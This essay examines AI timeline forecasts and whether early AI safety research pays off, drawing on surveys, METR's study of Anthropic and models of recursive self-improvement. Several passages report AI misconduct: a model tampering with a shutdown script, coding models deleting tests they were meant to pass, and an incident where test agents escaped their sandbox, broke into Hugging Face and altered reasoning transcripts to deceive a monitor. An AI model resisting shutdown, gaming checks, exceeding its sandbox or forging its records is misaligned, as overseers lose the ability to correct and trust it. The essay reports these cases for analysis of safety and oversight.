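Yudkowsky doesn't expect experts to warn that AGI is near. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. If the people who made these breakthroughs didn't foresee them, researchers outside the leading project are even less likely to. Yudkowsky also suspects that experts judge how far off AGI is by how hard their own work feels.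 But leading researchers' work always feels hard, because they are paid to work on problems that haven't become easy.

At one conference, a panel of well-known AI researchers had mostly agreed that AGI was very far off. Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, one suggested unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything. Another named a test of common sense that requires a program to work out what a pronoun refers to. The best programs then scored between 50% and 60%, and the panellist was confident they wouldn't reach 80% or 90%. A few months later, one scored about 70%. The prediction hadn't failed, but Yudkowsky argued that people who can say what AI won't be able to do in ten years should find it easy to say what it won't be able to do in two.

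His other evidence is a survey of machine-learning researchers from the same period. Respondents asked when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people gave a combined forecast of even odds within 121 years. For those asked about every task instead, the figure was 44 years. Yudkowsky attributed the gap to people guessing at something they couldn't estimate, guided by which answer sounded respectable. One commenter offered a more charitable explanation. The people asked about occupations had first given dates for several particular jobs, each harder to automate than the last, and may have pushed the final date back to stay consistent. Either way, a well-founded forecast shouldn't move by 77 years because of a small change in the question.

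The stories about Wright and Fermi have the same weakness as the one about Rutherford, because Yudkowsky chose cases in which the breakthrough came soon. He admits that others have correctly predicted that a technology was fifty years away, but argues that such predictions sound the same whether the real wait is fifty years or two. His argument doesn't show that AGI is near, but it is a good reason not to rely on experts to tell us when it is.

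Yudkowsky probably went too far in ruling out any signal that would make concern respectable. Many leading scientists signed the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023, and researchers have since found it far less embarrassing to worry in public. Some people also respond to the evidence alone, as François Chollet did when he brought his forecast forward after GPT-6 Astra's results on his games. But the disagreement has lasted, as Yudkowsky expected. When OpenAI's president suggested in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, Gary Marcus and others flatly disagreed, so even the arrival of AGI may not work as an alarm.

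An agreed signal might also come too late to be of much use. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, argue that AI systems doing AI research could compress years of progress into months. Governments couldn't write rules or train inspectors that quickly, so the paper recommends that they make plans in advance and put them into effect as evidence comes in. People who expect AGI to be distant therefore have a reason to prepare early if they think the last stage could be fast.

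### Which work to do early

None of these arguments shows that all safety work should start now. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) that some kinds of work lose most of their value if done too soon, and others if left too late.

Ord's reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness, meaning that the further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what would help. Someone might spend ten years on making self-improving AI safe and then discover that another danger was greater, that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway, or that regulation would have done more good. A person who waited would know more and could choose better. But Ord also gives four reasons for starting early.

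- Course setting means finding out whether a whole effort is going in the wrong direction. A correction does more good the sooner it comes.
- Self-improvement includes education, better organization and political influence. A degree is worth more at the start of a career because its owner has longer to use it.
- Growth means gaining money or people for later. Ord thought that an hour spent persuading others to join could well produce a hundred hours of work.
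- Serial depth is the number of stages that have to happen in order. Builders can't put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many of them there are.

Serial depth is the closest of these to Russell's argument, and it would justify treating the 15 years in the example as fixed. Ord was least sure about it. Examples from business suggested that a couple of years' notice was usually enough, and he didn't know how much more notice deep research would need.

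In 2014, surveys of experts put human-level AI 25 to 35 years away, about as far off as in the example. Ord thought that specific technical research done that early might have less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while work on growth or direction might have ten times the value it would have later. If exactly a tenth of the technical work's value carries over in the example, starting now leaves a 38% chance that AGI comes first, compared with 40% for waiting. Ord, one of the best-known advocates of taking existential risk seriously, therefore agreed with much of what Ng would say about technical work the following year.

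Ord did allow for some early technical research, mainly for its side effects. It could show whether the danger was real, make the subject respectable enough to attract other academics, and give a new movement something definite to work on. But a critic could say that putting recruitment ahead of research means growing the movement before anyone has shown that it can solve its problem. Ord is also a co-founder of effective altruism, whose influence inside AI companies Yann LeCun objects to.

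His more recent advice gives more weight to slow research. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord argues that people should plan both for AI that transforms the world soon and for AI that takes decades. He considers a project, such as a book, that needs five years to have an effect. If there is a one in five chance that the transformation comes first, the project loses only a fifth of its expected value, and it may still be better than anything quicker. He applies the same reasoning to foundational research, doctorates and new fields of study. When he met Allan Dafoe ten years earlier, he didn't know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", a field that now employs hundreds of people.

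Ord thinks no one should wait for the uncertainty to clear, since it probably won't until AI is already transforming the world, and by then only blunt responses will be left. He warns governments against planning only for whichever credible date they prefer. A government that did so would be like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. But he thinks the people already working on AI risk may be neglecting projects that take five years or more.

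### What lasted from the early agendas

In 2017 Yudkowsky cited three research agendas to support his claim that there was useful work to do. Two came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, and the third was the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Their later history is some of the best evidence on how much early work remains useful.

MIRI started with mathematics because it didn't know what kind of AI would come first. It wanted to understand how any highly capable machine should reason, including about things it hadn't had time to work out. Ordinary probability theory assumes a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, so it can't express sensible doubt about the trillionth digit of pi before the reasoner has computed it. In 2016 MIRI researchers published a solution called logical induction. It treats each mathematical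 statement as something to bet on and sets the odds so that no trader whose strategy can be computed quickly can win without limit while risking only a limited loss.

The theorem still holds, but the method is far too slow for practical use, and language models became capable without anything like it. In 2017 MIRI began a second line of research, which it kept mostly private, and in 2020 it announced that this research had largely failed. In early 2024 it made policy and public communication its priority, because it no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time.

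In 2015 MIRI researchers asked how to build a machine that would let people stop it. Russell explains why this is difficult. Whatever goal a machine has, it can't reach that goal if someone turns it off, so it has a reason to resist shutdown even if it has no desire to stay alive. The MIRI researchers tried adjusting the machine's rewards so that it would gain nothing by preventing a shutdown, but then it also had no reason to keep the stop button working or to build one into other machines it made. Ten years later, Palisade Research reported that OpenAI's o3 model had sometimes tampered with a script that was meant to shut it down. Researchers knew to test for this behavior because of the earlier mathematical work, although that work hadn't shown how to prevent it.

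In *Concrete Problems*, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues took the opposite approach and looked for problems that researchers could study in existing machine-learning systems. They illustrated five of them with an imaginary cleaning robot.

1. Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
2. Reward hacking: it gets its reward for seeing no mess, so it covers the mess up.
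3. Scalable oversight: it can't ask its owner about every object, but it has to learn to throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones.
4. Safe exploration: it may experiment with ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
5. Distributional shift: it learned to clean in a factory, and some of what it learned is dangerous in an office.

Reward hacking is the clearest case of early safety work identifying a problem that later appeared in practice. A coding model that deletes the tests it was supposed to pass is gaming its objective, as the robot did with the mess. Chan and colleagues list cheating on tasks and misrepresenting work among the weaknesses of current AI systems, and they consider the reliable use of AI to oversee other AI an unsolved problem. In 2017, some of the researchers who came up with the robot example also helped develop the method that became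 reinforcement learning from human feedback, now a standard way to train language models.

Much of the technical work on side effects and safe exploration has mattered less. Researchers designed penalties for changes that a machine couldn't undo, and tested them mostly on programs moving around small simulated grids. These penalties were hard to extend to a language model that works on a company's files, where almost every useful action changes something and the harm depends on what people wanted to keep. The problem remained, but it needed new methods.

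A critic might add that engineers would have noticed reward hacking anyway, as soon as it spoiled a product. That is probably true, and it is one of the risks on Ord's list. But the paper also made safety look like a normal subject for machine-learning researchers, as Ord would have predicted. Amodei and Olah later helped found Anthropic, which employs many safety researchers, though it also builds some of the most capable AI systems.

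Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, is harder to judge. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, by Anthropic's Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), describes the field's ambitious hope as reading a network "the way we read a computer program". A network consists of units called neurons, and training determines the strengths, or weights, of the connections between them. If each neuron stood for one idea, researchers could follow the weights from idea to idea and see how the network reached its answer.

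Unfortunately, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues found one in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Networks do this because they store more concepts than they have neurons. Researchers have developed ways to separate the mixture into clearer parts, but Turner and colleagues explain that this isn't enough. The connections between the parts also share limited space, so a strong connection may join two concepts that never occur together, and researchers can learn nothing from it about how the network works. They studied these misleading connections in a single-layer network, whereas the leading models have many layers.

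On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that its priorities had changed. Jack Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the team had mainly pursued a long-term plan to understand the mechanisms of networks fully, but that this had proved difficult. The team now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with some basic research on how models think. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier and explained it in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

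Lindsey's reasons are mostly about new demands on the team. Anthropic wants to catch bad behaviour as it happens, and so far people have done that largely by reading what a model writes while it works on a problem. But models are getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. Anthropic found this with Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are now good enough that Anthropic runs monitors based on them on its products, though the team doesn't think they are reliable enough to be the main defence.

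So the team has set aside full understanding as its main goal but kept many of the skills and ideas it gained in pursuing it. These still apply because the leading systems are still neural networks. If AGI turned out to be something else, much of their value would probably be lost. The change also fits the worry Ord raised in March, since a team with a long-term programme has turned to more urgent work. That may be the right choice for one company with models to monitor, but it would be a mistake if every team made it.

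These histories can't show whether the share of early work that carries over is nearer a tenth or a half, because nobody knows what would have happened without that work. They suggest that descriptions of problems last longer than solutions. Describing a problem also takes far fewer people than solving it; six people wrote *Concrete Problems*. On this evidence, a small AGI safety field made sense in 2016, but the case for thousands of researchers was weaker.

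### The Hugging Face break-in

By 2026 people had a reason to do safety work without relying on any forecast, because AI agents were already getting out of control. In July OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 agents it used internally. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an environment cut off from other systems. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents set up a message board to coordinate, got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face's systems to obtain private information, and tried to tamper with records of their actions.

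METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study the risks of advanced AI, spent six days investigating at OpenAI. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), a post on a personal blog, their main evidence was about 1,300 transcripts of AI agents' written reasoning. The agents had researched how to alter these transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. They had succeeded in altering parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated. The changes METR found were all small, but it couldn't rule out better forgeries that it had missed.

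Chan and colleagues use the break-in to illustrate a loss of oversight. They expect people to do less and less of the work in AI research, and so to lose the chance to notice problems and the expertise to fix them. More capable agents might then keep running outside their makers' computers, in networks that are hard to shut down. They think this could, at the extreme, lead to human extinction.

LeCun blames the people who ran the test. *'I think he's completely deluded'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LeCun thinks many AI companies don't understand even the basics of computer security. He thinks the agents did what people had asked of them, and that better sandboxes would have contained them. Anandi Hattiangadi, Julian Togelius and their co-authors likewise blame OpenAI's lax supervision. These critics think the break-in shows that the company was careless, but is little evidence about whether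 machines in general will escape human control.

The strongest evidence for their view comes from OpenAI's own report, which Henry quotes. It concluded that the system OpenAI now uses to monitor written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That system wasn't running at the time, so the incident doesn't show that monitoring is useless. This counts against the physicist Barak Shoshany, who, according to Henry, cited the incident as proof that containment and monitoring don't work.

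But LeCun's remark that the agents did what they were asked supports the case for safety work more than he seems to intend. OpenAI had asked each agent to complete a test alone, inside a sandbox. The agents pursued the test and treated those limits as obstacles. Russell had warned about machines like these, which pursue the goal people give them and ignore whatever people leave out or fail to enforce. Better sandboxes would have stopped these agents without changing what they were trying to do.

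OpenAI wasn't alone. Chan and colleagues cite reports from Anthropic on three real-world incidents in its own security tests, and from Britain's AI Security Institute on unauthorized behaviour by an agent. Lindsey writes that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. LeCun could reply that this only proves him right about the whole industry, but if several of the best-funded organizations in the field make the same kind of mistake within months, such mistakes are likely to continue even if they are "totally preventable".

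For the next few years, both explanations call for much the same work: stronger sandboxes, monitors that are always on, and people with the authority to stop a test. They differ on whether this will be enough for more capable systems. The attempts to alter the transcripts are a reason to doubt that it will, since a monitor that relies on what agents write can fail if they learn to write something else. When Steven Pinker argued that advanced societies have a culture of safety that will deal with AI's risks, Russell replied that such a culture consists of people pointing out how things might fail and finding ways to prevent it.

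The incident is weaker support for research on AGI as people imagined it in 2014, because seeing that the sandboxes were leaking didn't require logical induction. It does remove one objection to safety work, at least for current agents. Ng said he couldn't work on designs without knowing what they were, and those designs now exist. How useful the repairs will be for AGI depends on whether AGI develops from systems like these.

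The investigators also made little use of a decade of interpretability research. Henry searched METR's 91-page report for the word "interpretability" and did not find it. METR had no access to the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers no longer had access either. The available tools might not have helped much, since Google DeepMind's team had found that most of them work poorly on large models acting over long periods. Anthropic now has its interpretability team examine incidents involving its own models to find out what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

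## The evidence on how near AGI is

Work on sandboxes and monitors for today's agents is worth doing regardless of when AGI arrives. But most of the argument that safety research is premature depends on that date, which people can only estimate. They base their estimates on what researchers expect, how earlier forecasts turned out, what AI systems can do now, and how much those systems speed up the development of their successors.

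### What researchers expect

AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, has run the best-known surveys. The first, in 2016, went to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before. Yudkowsky criticized this survey, in which people asked when machines could do every task gave a much earlier date than people asked when machines could do every occupation. The researchers told both groups to think about what would be possible, not what firms would choose to adopt. AI Impacts repeated the questions in 2022 and again in 2023, when it surveyed authors from six conferences and journals.

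| Survey | Replies | Even odds for every task | Even odds for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | about 2060 | about 2137 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast for when AI could do every task hardly changed in six years, then came forward by 13 years in little more than a year, during which ChatGPT came out. Many of these researchers already knew the methods behind ChatGPT, so seeing the product probably changed their minds more than any calculation did.

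The answers to the two questions were still 69 years apart in 2023, so none of the years in the table is very reliable. Only about 15% of the people AI Impacts invited that year replied, and they did so before companies released models that reason at length before answering.

In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main professional society, published answers from 475 people, most of them academics, on whether scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Seventy-six percent thought it unlikely or very unlikely. The question was about a method, so a respondent could have given that answer and still expected the missing idea to turn up the following year. People often quote the result as evidence that AGI is far off, a mistake similar to Oren Etzioni's when he used answers about timing to draw a conclusion about danger. It's also unclear what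 counts as a "current approach" when companies keep changing how they train their models.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel uses a very strict definition of AGI, but its forecasts imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI before 2039. The panel answered in spring 2026, before GPT-6 Astra came out and most of the evidence below existed.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd scored AI forecasts covering 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to be earning at a rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they reached $100 billion in July. Todd himself was more bullish than most, yet he predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of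 the year, and models reached 94% by September.

The philosopher Dan Williams cites a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved one in July 2025. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) also says that a scenario Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about the years up to 2026 has held up surprisingly well. Kokotajlo later became the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research.

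This record is a good reason to distrust forecasts that models' test scores will rise slowly, but it is weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive. Todd could assess only forecasts that had come due, during a period of fast progress, and nobody can yet assess a forecast for 2050. People also expected driverless cars far too early, as Rodney Brooks often points out. A forecaster who underestimated test scores and sales may still be right about how long it will take AI to do a whole job.

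### What AI systems can do

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found it with the company's model, Claude, and a computer checked every step. Alpöge guided the approach but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's article on the proof. The month before, a paper by Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams used a proof by an internal Anthropic model to refute two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems. The gain in speed was tiny, but finding better algorithms is a large part of AI research.

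These results make it very hard to maintain that language models only repeat what people have already written, though Yann LeCun had already made an exception for mathematics. But mathematics suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check a proof, so a model can practise on a huge number of problems and learn from each success and failure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, explains that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to appear, as when a researcher chooses what to study next.

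METR, the group that helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, times skilled people on software tasks and then finds the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. It calls this length the model's time horizon. Williams reports that the horizon of leading models has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024.

Suppose a model can do tasks that take a person eight hours, and the length of task it can do doubles every three months. After six doublings, or 18 months, it could do tasks that take a person 512 hours, which is about three months of full-time work.

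In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. He or she found that the doubling time changed by at most 10%, although the horizons could be 2.3 times too long or too short. If the horizon doubles every three months, an error of that size would shift a forecast by less than four months.

A tenfold increase in the horizon doesn't always mean the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so a model needs fairly little improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one, but much more to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading models passed through the easier range in roughly 2023 and 2024, so the start of the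 faster trend overstates their progress, but this doesn't explain the growth since.

The most damaging objection is that the tasks may not resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the horizons that people infer from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published on how their own staff use AI. At a success rate of 80%, the inferred horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

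The 33-fold difference is about five doublings, so if the horizon on real work also doubled every three months, it would reach any given length about 15 months later than the benchmarks suggest. Naam's other finding matters more. OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict, and at a slower rate the delay would keep growing. But four months is a short period, and people may give AI harder work as it improves.

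METR has begun to test this kind of work too. On November 20 it published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these abilities are "getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote "AI as Normal Technology", welcomed the new tasks and said the results didn't surprise him.

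The Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents do freelance projects at least as well as the professionals whom clients had paid to do them. The best agent scored 2.5% at the time. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. This is a large improvement in 13 months, but the best agent's work was still worse than the professional's on most projects.

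In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six models on tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. The models relied on their first attempts, had trouble picking out the important findings, and preferred their own output to better work by people. Epoch's staff gave GPT-6.2 Astra an average mark of 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two models score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. The index therefore fails to measure something that matters a good deal at work.

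These tests show fast progress in almost every area but a persistent weakness in judgment. The fast progress on freelance projects is evidence that the gains extend beyond mathematics and code. But the models are still bad at recognizing which results are important and when a first attempt isn't good enough, and research depends heavily on both.

### METR's study of Anthropic

Benchmarks give only indirect evidence of how much AI speeds up AI research, so METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on released and unreleased models, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

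Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains how much the figure depends on the method. The main estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025 (1 = earlier pace) |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on the index | 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
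| The same, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The speed-up could therefore be very small or very large. Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, and METR gives two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

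METR is even less certain how much of the speed-up is due to AI. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through problems at length. People invented that method, so progress can speed up without AI doing the research. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training doesn't explain the acceleration. But it found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

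Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR writes that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster, which is plausible. It was also about to sell shares to the public and had an interest in appearing to move quickly. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, and reported that one team member had declined a job offer from the company. It also admits that it could lose access in future if it criticizes redactions.

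Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI means recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI), notes that the released models alone could support a less dramatic account, with a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. That account no longer fits once the unreleased models are added, and the estimate rises from about 1.7 to 1.9.

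In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning.

### How much faster the researchers are

Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has nearly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study.

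1. Models improve through better methods and through more computing power for training. If computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, methods have to improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so finding new methods three times as fast takes nine times as much labour. For a range of two to three, the answer is four to nine.
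3. People who work faster also use up the easy ideas sooner. After several months, keeping up the new pace might take about ten times as much labour.

Cotra suggests imagining that each researcher gets ten days of work done every day, including the thinking, reading and talking. This fits reports from Anthropic's staff, who used emoji in informal Slack polls to say how much the latest model sped up their work. The reported speedup reached 12 times in October.

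There are good reasons not to take that figure literally. METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May for its small sample and its wording, and because people find such things hard to judge. Anthropic's own *When AI builds itself* warns that an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt thought even a fourfold speed-up very unlikely that spring.

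The economist Karthik Tadepalli first endorsed METR's findings and then changed his mind. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), he calculates that if AI made everyone seven times faster, Anthropic should prefer firing 98% of its researchers to giving up its best models. He doubts the researchers would agree. OpenAI asked its own staff a similar question, and the median researcher would give up 40% of headcount, or 30% of the team's computing power, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times. Asking what people would give up is better than asking how many times faster AI makes them, because they have to think about what they would lose. But OpenAI's question leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave, and OpenAI may be getting less from its models than Anthropic is.

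Tadepalli's other explanation for the faster pace is more computing power for experiments, which METR didn't rule out. A company whose researchers have become more productive would want to give them more computers to test their ideas on. In a model Tadepalli borrows from Greenblatt, doubling this computing power relative to its trend multiplies the pace of progress by 1.24, and speed-ups like those in OpenAI's survey multiply it by a further 1.10 to 1.12. The combined factor of about 1.4 is well short of 1.9 but matches METR's figure for all developers. Tadepalli expects the true contribution of AI labour to be somewhat higher.

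He also points to Google DeepMind, which should have fallen further behind OpenAI and Anthropic if better internal models were the key to staying ahead. Instead, its Gemini 4 models caught up on public benchmarks in autumn 2026. Other advantages might explain this, such as more computing power or better ideas, so the evidence is suggestive at most.

Cotra's arithmetic shows how dramatic METR's finding would be if AI labour caused most of the acceleration. It also gives sceptics a reason to doubt that AI did, because researchers who were ten times faster should be easier to notice. AI is clearly speeding up research at Anthropic, but the public evidence can't show whether it accounts for most of the acceleration.

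### Whether AI progress could feed on itself

The most alarming forecasts depend on the acceleration continuing to grow. Chan and colleagues think it could, because AI is doing more and more of the work of building its successors. They cite figures from Anthropic, according to which AI completed 1% of the company's research and development with only high-level supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August.

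Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run enough AI to do the work of 20 million researchers, though they allow for a tenfold error either way. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and a model uses roughly 500,000 on a task that takes a researcher one working day. The estimate assumes that AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's systems.

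More researchers don't guarantee faster progress, because ideas get harder to find. Whether progress speeds up depends on the return to research effort, r, which is roughly the number of times software quality doubles when research effort doubles. Suppose that AI does all the research and that doubling software quality lets a company run twice as many AI researchers.

- If r is 1.4, doubling the workforce makes the software 2^1.4, or about 2.6, times as good. The workforce then grows by 2.6 times, which is more than the doubling that started it, so progress accelerates.
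- If r is 1, the software gets twice as good and the workforce doubles again. Progress continues at a constant rate.
- If r is 0.7, the software gets only 2^0.7, or about 1.6, times as good. Each round adds less than the one before, and progress slows down.

More formally, let A be the quality of the software and E the research effort. Chan and colleagues write the rate of improvement as

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

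Here λ measures how well extra researchers translate into extra progress, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the work, E is proportional to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ − β). This rate rises with A only if λ is greater than β, which means that r, or λ/β, is greater than 1.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r for three areas of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. With the average values of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the next takes about 3.4 and the one after that 2.6. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start.

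The evidence for the value of r is thin, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. The 90% intervals for the three areas run from 0.7 to 2.1, from 0.4 to 2.7 and from 1.1 to 3.2, so two of them include values at which progress fades. The estimates come from a period when computing power was also growing fast, and some software advances only help at large scale, so r may be lower when computing power is fixed. The number of researchers is a guess, based on Ho and Whitfill's count of people who had published papers in each area. But their figures leave out some kinds of improvement, such as better training after the main run, which could make r higher.

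Even a high r might not be enough for an intelligence explosion. Nobody knows whether testing an idea takes more computing power as models grow, but if it does, the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce one. The supply of internet text is also on track to be too small to sustain the current rate of progress after 2028, though models can learn from their own attempts wherever a computer can check the answer. Some tasks may be hard to automate. A large training run can also take three months or more, and if everything else were going ten times as fast, that would be equivalent to two and a half years of progress at today's rate.

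Economists' models often predict that capability will rise towards infinity by a fixed date. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this can't happen unless the time each generation of AI takes to build the next shrinks towards zero. If it always takes three months, there can be only four generations a year, however large each improvement is. Ord's mathematics still allows growth much faster than exponential, so it rules out only the most extreme version of an intelligence explosion. Four large improvements a year would leave safety researchers very little time between one system and the next.

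Chan and colleagues offer a "tentative" extrapolation of METR's trend, on which AI would automate projects lasting months by mid-2028. They say only that people should take seriously the possibility of fully automated AI research within the next few years. Anandi Hattiangadi and her co-authors treat them as forecasting it by 2028, which is a stronger claim than they make. Their calculation of a tenfold speed-up in a year and a half assumes that full automation has already happened, and they believe that current gains are still below the level needed to start an intelligence explosion. They also list most of the bottlenecks that Hattiangadi's group raises.

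### The forecasts for 2027

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027* in April 2025, has changed its forecasts repeatedly. By the end of 2025 it had moved them a few years later, partly because it expected a smaller speed-up from AI before full automation. In August 2026 Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. A company with such an AI would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI.

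METR's report changed that. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They calculate that AI has made progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which is five months ahead of the original scenario.

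Their estimates for the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher range from February 2027 to mid-2028. Extrapolating the recent improvement in models' research judgment gives July or September 2027. Extrapolating the growth in the amount of Anthropic's work that AI does gives late 2027, and extrapolating the speed-up that staff report in their own work gives mid-2028. The group's full mathematical model, restricted to cases that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027.

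Most of these methods rely on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If AI has sped up Anthropic's research less than METR thinks, or if the speed-up doesn't last, most of these dates will be too early.

The size of the change is also a reason for caution. Three months earlier, the chance of a 1.7-times speed-up by November was below 4% even in the most aggressive version of the group's model. The world may have changed faster than the model allowed. But METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of 1.3, and when an uncertain measurement conflicts with a confident model, the truth often lies between them. Lifland and colleagues publish their methods and admit that there may be errors, which makes their forecast easy to criticize and more useful than most.

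Mowshowitz is at least as worried as they are but gives lower odds. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under", and would find it surprising but not shocking if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He worries that people have begun to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the normal expectation. He thinks a plan that fails if AI takes longer is as bad as one that assumes there is plenty of time.

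METR studied how fast Anthropic automates AI research. Tadepalli's main objection is that even fully automating that research wouldn't show that AI could do everything else. To learn medicine or management, a system may need data that research inside an AI company can't supply, however clever it is, and collecting that data may take years. METR's report gives people who already believed this no reason to change their minds.

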